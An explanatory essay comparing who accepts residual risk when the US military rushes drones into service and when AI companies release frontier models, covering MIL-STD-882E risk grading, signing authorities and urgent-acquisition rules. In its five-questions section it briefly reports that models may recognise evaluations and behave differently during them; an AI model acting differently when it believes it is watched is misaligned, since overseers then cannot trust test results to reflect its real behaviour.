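# Who Accepts the Remaining Risk When Untested Weapons Are Fielded and Frontier AI Models Are Released

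## What it means to accept residual risk

Risk acceptance is the decision to go ahead despite the danger that remains after testing and safeguards. The person who decides usually imposes that danger on others. US military officials make such decisions when they send weapons to troops, sometimes before normal testing has finished. AI companies make them when they release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

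Suppose an Army official receives an urgent request for small surveillance drones for a brigade that leaves in three weeks. Tests have shown that a damaged cell in the drones' lithium batteries can catch fire on the charger, and a better battery is months away. The official approves the drones on condition that soldiers charge them outdoors. This case is hypothetical, but in April 2025 an Army project office did answer an urgent request to send small drones to a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, according to the U.S. Army's *Army accelerates fielding of advanced SUAS, enhancing combat capabilities* (2025). Navy SBIR's *Engineering Process Guide* (2023), written for small contractors, warns that lithium batteries pose a fire risk to people, vessels and facilities. Yet Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), told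 the services that battery certifications should take no more than a week. "We need these batteries yesterday," the Navy's deputy director for operational energy, Daphne Fuentevilla, told an interviewer that summer, according to Defense One (2025). She expected standard designs to help manage the risk when urgent deployments shorten the safety assessment, according to DroneXL (2025), a drone news site.

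The AI counterpart is Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.1. In the model's *System Card* (2026), the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty," that the model could not yet replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic released the model with the biological safeguards it had used on the previous version. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the release plans that follow from it. Anthropic (2026) reported similar uncertainty about automated AI research in February 2026, writing that it was finding it harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed the relevant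 threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like.

### Hazard, risk and acceptance

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event, or "mishap", causing death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment (Rodriguez, 2012, *MIL-STD-882E*, presented to a defense engineering conference). Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability, and the military grades it from low to high. In the drone case, the flawed cell is the hazard, the fire is the mishap, and the risk depends on both how bad a fire would be and how likely it is.

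Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organization has put all its chosen safeguards in place. The organization may have passed over a stronger safeguard because of cost or delay. One product can also have two residual risks if it is offered with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is for everyone, while Mythos is for organizations that apply for access.

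The current military standard no longer uses the term "residual risk". Its previous version, 882D, defined "residual mishap risk" as the risk left after engineers had implemented or exhausted every mitigation technique. Rodriguez gave two reasons for dropping the term. First, in March 2007 the Department of Defense began to require risk acceptance before any exposure of people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, while the older concept required it at only one point. Second, the older concept encouraged programs to declare hazards "closed" and then stop looking for further reductions. The current standard uses "event risk", the risk from a hazard in a particular configuration during a particular test, demonstration or fielding. According to a briefing from the defense industry association NDIA, an acceptance therefore holds only for a given configuration, use and environment,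 and one hazard may need several acceptances.

AI companies have kept the older vocabulary. Anthropic's policy refers to the "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a step called "systemic risk acceptance determination", in which the company weighs residual risk. The term is useful for comparing the two fields, provided we include the military's correction that somebody has to accept the risk before each new exposure, because a signature at the end of development comes too late to cover the test crew.

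Risk acceptance is a decision to impose a stated residual risk. The acceptance authority is the person or body that the applicable rules empower to make that decision. MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. I doubt a better definition exists, although this one sounds circular.

 No measurement can show that a chance of fire is acceptable. Someone with the power to decide has to say so.

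### Five acts that people confuse

An adviser gathers evidence and states a judgment that somebody else may overrule. When soldiers try out prototypes, the Army Evaluation Center identifies the hazards, checks the measures taken against them, determines the residual risk and issues a Safety Release. *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*, by the center's technical director (Sumpter, 2025), describes this document as an input to the unit commander's own risk assessment. The commander decides, but a missing Safety Release can still hold up a trial, because the Army requires one for many trials. Other advisers can only warn. The Daily Beast quoted a memo in which an Army safety specialist wrote that, in the rush to field drones, "basic explosive safety principles are being ignored". In AI, the testing organization METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before release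 and reported that it was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR had no vote on the release, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

Certifying a product or an organization means formally stating that it has met set requirements. For the Navy's lithium batteries, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Lithium Batteries* lists four steps: the school submits a request with safety data, approved staff test the battery, technical agents review the results, and the Naval Sea Systems Command sends a letter recommending the battery for a particular use and environment. That letter is valuable evidence, but it doesn't settle whether a given mission justifies the remaining fire risk. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company kept its main procedural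 commitments. The policy expressly excludes substantive outcomes from that review, so a company could pass one like it and still have released a model that it should have held back.

Accepting the risk means deciding, in light of the advice and certificates, that the remaining danger is worth imposing. Authorizing release means putting the product into use, which depends on more than safety. In the Army, this is called materiel release, the decision that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable enough to issue to soldiers. A shortage of spare parts can therefore hold back a drone even after the right official has accepted its dangers. Releasing a drone without anyone accepting its dangers is more worrying. Hegseth's memo directed the military departments to exempt drones in the two lightest classes from materiel release requirements, with few exceptions, and allowed colonels and Navy captains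 to buy, test and train with them. The exempt drones still have the battery hazard. If no other step prompts a commander to consider whether to accept that risk, the commander may impose it without having made that decision.

Legal liability concerns who answers to a court or regulator afterwards. OpenAI's framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. Neither company is the person who approves a model. A duty to comply with a safety law also differs from a duty to compensate people who are injured.

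### The normal path to use

A weapon normally begins with a military need and a contract to develop something to meet it. Engineers look for hazards in the design and remove or reduce them. Developmental tests show whether the weapon meets its specifications, and operational tests show whether ordinary troops can use it in realistic conditions. An official called the milestone decision authority approves the moves into development, production and fielding, and the Army also requires a step called materiel release before it issues equipment to soldiers. The Army's Short Range Reconnaissance program, which buys small drones for platoons, illustrates parts of this path. The U.S. Army's *Army begins production of second tranche of short-range reconnaissance UAS* reports that the first batch began to reach units in September 2022 and had since equipped more than 16 brigades. The U.S. Army's *Army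 Executes Next-Generation Platoon-Level Short Range Reconnaissance Fly-Off* describes a competition in Alabama in June 2026, where manufacturers and government evaluators gathered flight data for the next generation.

Developers train a frontier model, which is a neural network, on very large amounts of text and other data, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Evaluators next look for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI starts with tests that can be run at scale and measure proxies for a capability. A weak result can help rule the capability out, but a strong one does not prove that it exists, so the company then weighs further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behavior. Staff add safeguards, assess the remaining risk and seek approval, and the developer publishes a system card describing the tests. For example, Anthropic's *System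 Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers weapons, automated AI research, cyberattacks and the risk of the model acting against its developers' intentions. Exposure can start well before the public release because developers use new models internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review process for internal use. The public may learn of the risk later, because the company's policy gives it 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analyzed.

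### Five questions for any acceptance

1. Do the rules name the acceptance authority? Anthropic's policy names two offices. OpenAI's framework describes how "we" assess residual risk and when a model "may be approved", and refers readers to an appendix of another company document for more on who governs deployment. A name worked out after an accident is a poor substitute for one on paper beforehand.

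2. Did that person know the evidence and its gaps? Harris (2026), in *ATEC accelerates safety confirmation for Skyhammer c-UAS*, describes how an Army test manager produced a safety document for a British counter-drone system in five days, reviewing manuals and putting questions to the vendor. A commander who reads the result ought to know how it came about. For AI, one gap is that models may recognize a test and behave differently in it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found strong signs of such recognition shaping the model's choices in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and argues that the company gave little indication of how far this changed the model's behavior.

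3. Could that person have refused? Hegseth wrote that "our major risk is risk-avoidance" and called for rating contracting officers and program executives partly by speed of delivery. An official under those terms may hold a veto on paper and pay for using it. A chief executive faces competitors instead, and Anthropic's policy concedes that the company cannot commit to its own recommendations for the industry if others ignore them.

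4. Did anyone speak for the people exposed? In the US military a user representative speaks for the units that will operate a system, and must formally concur before anyone accepts its serious or high risks, according to the acquisition reference site AcqNotes. The public has no such representative at an AI company. The nearest thing at Anthropic is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed to have no financial stake in the company. It normally receives a risk report after the executives have approved it. The trust and the board must give their own approval only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what other developers' models already pose.

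5. Is there a dated record that someone must revisit? Army testers used to write Safety Releases for one unit and one place, with an expiry date. Sumpter reports that some now have no expiry date, provided the hardware and software stay the same, which puts the burden on whoever is supposed to notice a change. When experience after fielding reveals a new or greater hazard, the military's rules require a fresh acceptance, as AcqNotes explains. OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. For its most capable models it also decides every six months whether to update the report, though it can skip the update if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

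### Where the comparison breaks down

Weapon hazards to users can often be counted. Engineers can record how many batteries burn per thousand charges, and NDIA training material advises them to use representative data where it exists. In that material, "improbable" generally means less than one in a million. OpenAI's framework concerns harms such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, and there is no long record of such incidents caused by AI from which to calculate a rate. The company estimates probabilities for several kinds of harm, but it relies heavily on capability tests and what it calls a holistic judgment. When it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has treated the threshold as crossed. This is a cautious way to handle doubt about what a model can do, but it doesn't establish how likely harm is. Anthropic's September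 system card for Fable 5.1 raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but readers cannot convert those words into a frequency. The difference between weapons and AI models is smaller for the newest weapons. AcqNotes points out that the military standard also covers hazards from autonomy and AI, for which a hurried program may have hardly any failure data.

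Soldiers also belong to the organization that accepts the risk on their behalf. They may be no freer to refuse a drone than a bystander is to refuse an AI release, but they have training, a chain of command and a representative in the process, and the drone that might burn them may also protect them. Most people who would be harmed by a catastrophic misuse of AI have no relationship with the developer. Civilians near a battlefield are in a similar position, and the Pentagon's system safety specialists have begun to consider them. *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (Hales, 2023) lists civilian harm alongside a 2023 change to the standard.

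The two cases also differ in intent. A mishap is by definition unintentional, so the standard's method covers a battery fire but not the harm a weapon is meant to inflict. Much of the danger from a frontier model comes from people who would deliberately misuse it. Unlike a battery fault, attackers keep adapting to get around safeguards, and Anthropic's policy gives this as a reason the company cannot guarantee that its protections against weapons misuse will hold.

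## How the US military decides who may sign

In the US military, how senior an official must be to accept a risk depends on how the program grades that risk. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) contains the grading method, and a separate instruction specifies which official may accept each grade. A grading mistake misinforms whoever makes the decision, and it can also send the decision to the wrong official.

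### From hazard to risk level

The program manager, who runs a single weapons program, and the contractor first write down how they will handle hazards. They then look for hazards in the hardware, the software, and how and where people will use the system, with help from accident records for similar equipment. Each hazard goes into a tracking system with the mishaps it could cause, the measures against it and, later, every acceptance of its risk.

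Engineers next grade severity by what the mishap could do. Meeting any one criterion in a row is enough.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | Significant and irreversible |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million | Significant but reversible |
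| Marginal | Lost workdays | $100,000 to under $1 million | Moderate and reversible |
| Negligible | Injury without a lost workday | Under $100,000 | Minimal |

The top severity category has no upper limit, so a hazard that could kill one soldier gets the same grade as one that could kill a ship's whole crew.

The mandatory part of the standard describes probability mostly in words, such as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item". An appendix gives example numbers, and the table below combines them with the risk matrix.

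| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to under 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to under 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to under 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

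A sixth level, "eliminated", is only for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot lower a hazard to this level. A hazard that could kill someone therefore ranks at least medium as long as it exists.

The percentages depend on a unit of exposure, which someone must choose. The appendix allows several, such as one item's life, a missile firing, a flight hour or a mile driven. Programs may also use different probability bands if their service formally approves them. The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020) sets its own bands for aircraft, measured per flying hour or per sortie. It rates a fatal mishap expected once in 10,000 flying hours as "probable", which makes it a high risk. Under the standard's example bands, with the same unit, the mishap would be "remote" and only a serious risk.

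After grading the risk, the program tries to reduce it, using methods that the Department of Defense standard ranks by effectiveness. The best is a design that removes the hazard, followed by design changes that make the mishap less likely or less severe, engineered devices that interrupt it, and alarms. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and programs should avoid relying on them alone when the mishap could be catastrophic or critical. In the hypothetical case that opened the previous section, the order to charge the brigade's drones outdoors is a procedure, so if a battery fire could kill, the official is relying on the kind of protection the standard ranks last.

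The team must then verify that the measures are in place and work. What remains goes to someone for acceptance.

### The ladder of signers

The standard itself names no signers. Those appear in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88 Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020):

- The program manager accepts low and medium risks.
- An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, accepts serious risks.
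- The component acquisition executive, the top acquisition official of a military department or other defense component, accepts high risks. The instruction also allows the defense acquisition executive, who sits above the departments, to do so.

The program's lead systems engineer must document that the right person has accepted each risk. When several services share a program, the signers come from the service that leads it.

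The acquisition reforms of 2025 and 2026 renamed the officials at the middle level of signing authority. Hegseth announced in November 2025 that program executive officers would become portfolio acquisition executives, with more freedom to move money and trade away requirements. The Pentagon's acquisition chief, Michael Duffey, described the aim as a shift from compliance to "calculated risk-taking", according to Army Times' *Pentagon wants calculated risk culture in weapons buying revamp* (2025). The Air Force changed the title of all its program executive officers on July 4, 2026. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), a notice for Air Force acquisition staff, treats the two titles as synonyms in the service's process guide until the relevant policy changes. Army acquisition executive Brent Ingraham promised that "all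 acquisition authorities will remain intact", according to the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster*.

Serious risks now appear to go to the portfolio acquisition executive, while the program manager and the component acquisition executive accept the same levels of risk as before. In the Army, portfolio acquisition executives have also decided on materiel release since July 2026. *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* (McCallum, 2026) presents this as giving authority to the leader who is accountable for delivery. The change makes it easier to identify the responsible person afterwards. It also means that the official who accepts a weapon's serious risks has to answer for how quickly it arrives, and that one fewer official outside the portfolio can refuse its release.

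Local rules further complicate who may sign. A U.S. Air Force supplement from May 2026 lets the commander of the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, which runs test facilities, approve high risks without first consulting anyone outside the complex. Higher safety offices learn of the decision within five working days. The complex also uses its own matrix, in which the standard's "serious" becomes "medium", so readers of its paperwork need to know which scale the author used. At the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, which manages many aircraft programs, staff who are unsure who should decide must ask a center safety official, who gets direction from the policy offices (U.S. Air Force, 2023). The center also keeps a database where safety staff can see the high and serious risks that senior officials have accepted.

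The standard may change too. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega, two officials in the Pentagon's engineering office, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in it and was considering a successor, 882F. The Arnold supplement still cites 882E.

### Acceptance before exposure

Someone must accept a risk before people are exposed to it, so the first signature often has to come before the first test. Karen Gill, a consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton, told a defense engineering conference in 2012 that before each test, or each series of tests with the same configuration and surroundings, the program must review the test plan for hazards and have someone accept the risks. A test may pose dangers that field use doesn't, or include safeguards that troops won't have. Engineers who charge a prototype battery inside a blast-proof cabinet face a different risk from soldiers who charge it beside their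 bunks, so accepting the risk in the first setting doesn't cover the second.

When the system goes to the troops, the official must accept its risk as it stands that day. The standard has a separate term, "target risk", for the level the program aims to reach once all its planned measures are in place. If a safer battery is six months away, the official must accept the risk of the battery soldiers will receive. Urgent fielding has special procedures, but they start from this rule.

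Any new or greater risk in equipment already in use requires a new acceptance. When a program manager identifies a new high risk in a fleet of aircraft, the component acquisition executive must accept it immediately or the fleet must stop flying. Air Force official Forbes (2015) called this an "impossible situation" in *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems*.

In September 2015 the Air Force adopted a workaround. The program manager had 24 hours to report a high risk to the acquisition executive and the commander who represented the users. The risk was then automatically accepted for an interim period, typically several days, unless one of them objected. The manager used that time to warn units, look for quick fixes and prepare a fuller request. This kept aircraft available, but it treated the lack of an objection as acceptance of a high risk. It also let the program manager, who normally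 could not accept a high risk, decide how long the interim acceptance would last. If the risk could not be reduced further, the eventual acceptance could last for the rest of the aircraft's life.

A risk acceptance that lasts the whole life of an aircraft will outlast the signer's time in the job. The U.S. Air Force airworthiness bulletin requires a program that wants one to set a date for redoing the assessment and to have a way of informing the signer's successors. Without the second requirement, a new official could be responsible for a danger without having heard of it.

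### What the users' signature adds

In 2006 the Pentagon was drafting the rule that a user representative must concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, according to NDIA conference material. When a system is fielded, the representative is the command or agency that the military has designated to speak for the system's users when it sets requirements. For a test, it is the command responsible for the people and equipment at risk. In both cases the Department of Defense standard requires the representative to be equivalent in rank to the official accepting the risk, so if a general accepts it, another general or a civilian of similar seniority must concur.

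Under the U.S. Air Force bulletin, the commander of the lead command, the major command that represents an aircraft's users, accepts high risks to aircraft in normal operations. That command's operations, logistics and safety staff accept serious risks. In developmental testing, a center commander accepts high risks and a group commander accepts serious ones.

Accounts differ on how much power concurrence gives the user representative. Gill described it as a recommendation and noted that the acceptance authority could still decide against accepting the risk. Forbes wrote that users could prevent an acceptance, and that this was necessary because they, not the acquisition officials, would be exposed. Both can be right if the representative can stop the acquisition executive from accepting the risk but can't force the executive to accept it. The standard supports this reading, since it requires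 concurrence before the decision.

The user representative's refusal can stop acquisition officials from accepting a risk, but it does not always keep the equipment out of use. If the representative and the acquisition executive could not agree to accept a high risk on an aircraft, Forbes explained, the commander of each command flying it decided whether to ground its own aircraft or accept the risk and keep flying. Neither the acquisition executive nor the user representative could ground the fleet. Commanders also have separate authority over operational risks, which come from the mission rather than the equipment.

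The representative's concurrence is better understood as a check than as consent by the soldiers. The standard doesn't require anyone to ask them, and it gives an individual soldier no right to decline. Because the representative must be of equal rank, higher risks go to more senior representatives, who are less likely to use the equipment themselves. A commander also wants the equipment for the mission and may reasonably accept a danger that some of the troops would refuse. The check is still useful because the representative is responsible for the people exposed and does not run the program's budget or schedule. At medium risk, however, the representative still takes part, but the program manager can sign without formal concurrence.

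### A battery that has never caught fire

Suppose engineers test 400 of the drone batteries, each through a full life of charging, and none catches fire. A fire in a barracks could kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic. The grade now depends only on the probability that a battery will cause a fatal fire during its life. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume any fire could be fatal and count every fire.

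If the probability of a fire is *p*, the chance of seeing no fires in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which is close to 3/*n*. For 400 trials without a fire, the bound is about 0.75%. If the rate were any higher, 400 trials would produce at least one fire more than 95% of the time. A rate of 0.75% is "occasional", and a catastrophic hazard with that probability is high risk. With 4,000 trials without a fire, the bound falls to about 0.075%, which is "remote", and the risk becomes serious.

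An engineer in a hurry might instead judge a fire improbable because no battery has ever caught fire. The matrix would then rate the risk as medium.

| Evidence and how the engineer reads it | Probability used | Risk level | Who signs | Must the users concur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fires in 400 lifetimes, 95% upper bound | 0.75% | High | Component acquisition executive | Yes |
| No fires in 4,000 lifetimes, 95% upper bound | 0.075% | Serious | Program or portfolio executive | Yes |
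| No fires in either test, read as "improbable" | Under one in a million | Medium | Program manager | No |

The tests alone cannot justify the third reading, because it would take about 3 million lifetimes without a mishap to bring the 95% bound below one in a million. The risk is still high at 50% confidence, where the bound for 400 trials is about 0.17%.

Limited testing can therefore raise or lower the rank of the official who must sign. If the risk is rated by an upper bound on the failure rate, a small test sends the decision to a more senior official, and more trials without a failure can bring it down a level. If "no failures" counts as "improbable", the incentive is to test less, because a smaller test is more likely to show no failures. Suppose a battery's true fire rate is one in 1,000, which is just enough for high risk. A test of 400 would show no fires about 67% of the time,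 and the program manager would then sign alone. A test of 4,000 would show no fires only about 2% of the time.

A program can sometimes have good grounds for rating a fire "improbable." It may have records from millions of similar cells in civilian use, or an analysis showing that a fire would need several independent protections to fail together. The Department of Defense standard allows both kinds of evidence, and 400 trials without a fire would then be only a small part of the case. The upper bound is also higher than the best estimate of the fire rate, so a program that always used it would need very senior people to accept the risk for some fairly safe equipment. But whoever signs should be able to see whether the low number rests on evidence like this or only on the absence of a fire in the trials.

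The standard's mandatory sections set no confidence level and contain no rule for a test with zero failures. Programs should preferably use representative data on how often mishaps occur, but where none exist, they may rely on the verbal descriptions. They must document any numerical definitions of probability they use. The appendix defines frequency as the actual or expected number of mishaps divided by the exposure, so using the actual number from the battery test gives a frequency of zero.

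The choice of unit gives similar room to change the risk level. If a battery lasts for 300 charges, a bound of 0.75% per lifetime is about 0.0025% per charge. That is "remote" on the same example bands, so the risk falls from high to serious although nothing about the battery has changed. Counting fires across the whole fleet can raise the level instead. With 10,000 batteries, even the lower bound of 0.075% allows seven or eight fires. The standard describes an "occasional" hazard in a fleet as one that "will occur several times", so on that reading the risk is high again.

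The U.S. Air Force has a partial remedy for aircraft. A technical airworthiness authority, or an engineer with delegated powers, must approve the severity and probability before anyone accepts the risk. The Air Force bulletin also requires an estimate of the losses expected over a stated future period, so that officials don't overlook the total when the chance per flight is small. Officials elsewhere can get much of the same protection by asking how many trials support the rating "improbable", what each trial consisted of, and what the upper bound on the probability is.

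### Grading software

Software needs a different method because the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine, according to the Department of Defense standard. Most software is specific to its application, so past failures of other software are a poor guide. Engineers therefore combine the severity of the possible mishap with how much control the software has over it.

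There are five levels of software control. At the first and highest level, the software controls dangerous hardware and leaves no time for anything else to detect a fault and intervene. At the second, an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene, or an operator must respond immediately to what the software displays. At the third, a person or another system must complete the software's command, and redundant protections guard against each hazard. At the fourth, the software informs an operator's decisions, but the operator doesn't need to act to avoid a mishap. At the fifth, the software has no effect on safety.

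Control and severity together determine the software criticality index, a number from 1 to 5 that sets how much work the program must do. Consider software that stops the battery charger when a cell overheats. If nothing else could cut the power in time, the control level is the highest and, because a fire could kill, the index is 1. Engineers must then analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Adding an independent thermal cutoff may lower the control level by one, but the index for a catastrophic mishap is still 1 at that level. If the charger meets the conditions for the third level, the index becomes 2 and engineers no longer have to analyze the code.

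If the tasks for index 1 are unspecified or incomplete, the program must record the software's contribution to risk as high, a consequence that the battery test lacked. The default is serious for index 2 and medium for index 3. When the contribution is high, the program manager must decide in writing whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment for the component acquisition executive, who has the authority to accept a high risk. The guidance on software also advises programs to treat insufficient evidence as risk.

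In one example from the guidance, once the work is complete, assessors grade each defect found by counting the safeguards that remain between it and a mishap. A defect that could lead directly to a catastrophic or critical mishap is high risk. If one independent interlock or human action remains, the risk is serious. With two it is medium, and with three it is low. Assessors don't have to invent a failure rate, but the count is reliable only if the safeguards are independent. If a thermal cutoff reads the same faulty sensor as the charger's software, the two will fail together, and an assessor who counts the cutoff as a separate safeguard will rate the risk too low and send the decision to someone too junior.

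## Who decides when an urgent weapon skips normal testing

Commanders at war sometimes need equipment before engineers can gather the evidence for an ordinary risk grade. The Pentagon has a faster route for this, called urgent capability acquisition. It serves urgent operational needs, which are validated requests for equipment that is needed in a current or imminent conflict and that the military can provide in under two years. DoD Instruction 5000.81, in force since December 2019, sets the rules. The Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025) reprints that instruction word for word and adds the service's rules on who may hold each power.

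Under the instruction, the milestone decision authority decides which known dangers to the troops are acceptable. Some official training material assigns that decision to the combatant commander, the senior US officer in charge of operations in a region or function. The difference matters if a weapon injures its users and investigators ask who accepted the risk.

### From a request to a decision maker

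Suppose Army and Air Force units share an air base during an ongoing operation, and attackers keep getting close to the fence without being seen. A squadron commander asks for small surveillance drones. The only model available in quantity uses the battery from the previous section, which went through 400 test lifetimes without a fire.

Anyone may write such a request, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* from DAU, the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff. The first general, admiral or equivalent civilian in the chain of command must certify that the need is urgent. The combatant command then decides whether to forward the request to the Joint Staff, which supports the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

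The Chairman is responsible for validating the need. Under the Department of Defense's *Rapid Fulfillment of Combatant Commander Urgent Operational Needs* (2022), the Chairman should consider how leaving the gap unfilled would affect the mission or the safety of US forces. The Chairman is therefore judging the danger of going without drones, and can't judge the battery because nobody has to have chosen a drone yet.

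The Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell then assigns the work to a military department or other component, in this case the Air Force. The Air Force's acquisition executive must immediately appoint a program manager and a milestone decision authority. In very rare cases, the Pentagon's acquisition chief chooses the milestone decision authority instead. The chief can also bar any program from the urgent route.

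Some urgent needs stay within one service. In the Air Force, a deputy chief of staff validates these needs, and the assistant secretary for acquisition designates the milestone decision authority. The Space Force has its own two officials for these jobs.

The first part of this route has changed since August 2025, when the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* ordered a major reform of how the military settles joint requirements. (Department of War is the administration's newer name for the Department of Defense.) The Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced the old system on January 15, 2026, according to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. According to undated slides from MHSRS, a military health research symposium, the Joint Staff's J-8 directorate validates needs from ongoing conflicts within 15 days, while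 a council of senior officers validates needs for anticipated conflicts. The first equipment should follow within a year and the full capability within two.

The same officials still appear to have the power to accept risks, since DAU's log lists no version of Instruction 5000.81 after 2019. But the Air Force edition came out five weeks before the old requirements system ended and still refers readers to that system, so anyone with a live request should check who validates it now.

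### What the urgent route shortens

Before development starts, the milestone decision authority checks that the equipment can be fielded within two years, needs little development, uses proven technology, and can be bought under a fixed-price contract. The same official may grant exceptions to all four conditions.

The milestone decision authority also approves the testing approach. Urgent programs generally don't need the test and evaluation master plan that normal programs have, but the official may ask for a shorter plan listing the schedule, types of test, test environment and equipment required. For the drones, testing might consist of a week of flying and charging at a test range.

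The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation monitors all urgent programs and can place some under closer oversight. For those programs, the director approves the operational and live-fire test plans, which the services must submit 60 days before testing begins. The services approve the plans for other programs, which may need only a "rapid and focused" operational assessment before deployment, according to DAU's *Test & Evaluation*. The Secretary of Defense may also let certain programs postpone some tests until after fielding if the tests would unnecessarily delay the equipment.

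Urgent programs also require less paperwork. The program manager writes a brief acquisition strategy in any suitable form, and officials tailor or waive regulatory requirements as they see fit. The program manager must still assess and document safety risks, but DAU notes that the rules set no particular format. An urgent program could describe the battery's risk in a sentence in a briefing, without the severity, probability and place in the risk matrix that an ordinary program would give it. That makes it harder for an official to tell a high risk from a medium one.

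The 2015 version of the rules said that formal milestone events might not be required, but the comparison in DAU's *Responsibilities* shows that the 2019 version dropped that sentence. The milestone decision authority now has to approve the start of development and later the start of production and deployment, and record the decisions in a memorandum that an investigator can at least request.

DAU's case for urgent fielding is that "fast is more important than perfect", and it prefers a 70% solution today to a complete one in five years. It calls the 70% figure notional and concedes that urgent fielding increases risks "for all parties". The argument is strong when the equipment protects people. If the drones would have spotted an attack, each extra month of battery testing leaves the base without that warning. The program manager must therefore consider the risk to the requesting commander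 if no effective solution arrives in time. Including that risk makes the comparison between fielding early and waiting fairer, but it also gives everyone in the process a reason to describe the need as desperate.

### The power to leave a danger unfixed

During development, the program assesses the equipment's performance, safety, survivability and other qualities. The instruction does not require every deficiency, even one that concerns safety, to be fixed before production or deployment. The milestone decision authority consults the users and the requirements validator, then determines "which deficiencies must be resolved and what risks can be accepted".

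Suppose the short test program for the drones finds that a battery cell damaged in a hard landing can catch fire on the charger. A safer battery is six months away. The milestone decision authority could wait for it, buy fireproof charging cabinets, send only a few drones, or send them all with an order to charge outdoors. The authority makes this decision, even if squadron officers prefer the last option and the Joint Staff agrees with them.

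Before production, the milestone decision authority must also determine whether the drones have had adequate review, perform satisfactorily and are ready to deploy. Testers advise on this, and if the program is under the operational test director's oversight, the director must agree. The authority then decides whether to produce the drones and, "in coordination with the requester/user", whether to field them.

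The unit must receive technical data that includes the known hazards and the accepted mishap risks. According to the instruction, risks are accepted so that users can develop tactics and procedures that reduce the danger. For example, an airman who knows about the damaged cells can inspect batteries after a hard landing.

None of this works for a hazard that nobody has found, and a week of tests will find fewer hazards than a year would. If nobody charged the batteries in desert heat, the milestone decision authority has no documented heat risk to accept, and the airmen don't know to prepare for one. A careful official would list the missing test as a risk. The review before production is a good time to do this, because the official can compare the approved test plan with the tests that were done.

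### Does the combatant commander accept the risk?

In one answer, DAU tells program managers to brief the combatant command on what the equipment can and cannot do, and says the command "determines if the known risks are acceptable". Another answer also says the command decides whether the solution and its risks are acceptable for fielding. But the same set of answers twice quotes the instruction's rule that the milestone decision authority determines which risks can be accepted. A program manager who read only the first answer could leave the briefing believing the command had accepted the battery risk.

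The commander has four roles that are easy to run together:

| Commander's role | What it involves | Who makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting | Identifying the need, ranking it and sending it to the Joint Staff | The Joint Staff or its council validates the need |
| Being consulted | Advising, as one of the users, on which deficiencies matter | The milestone decision authority |
| Coordinating on fielding | Working out with the program whether and when the equipment should arrive | The milestone decision authority |
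| Commanding use | Deciding whether troops in the region use the equipment, and how | The commander |

The instruction's wording counts against the view that the commander accepts the risk. For programs under oversight, it requires the "concurrence" of the operational test director, which gives the director a veto. For users, it requires only "consultation" on deficiencies and "coordination" on fielding. The Department of Defense directive on urgent needs also lists combatant commanders' duties, and accepting the equipment's risks is not among them. Commanders identify, assess, prioritize and submit needs, and name a representative to a senior oversight group when asked.

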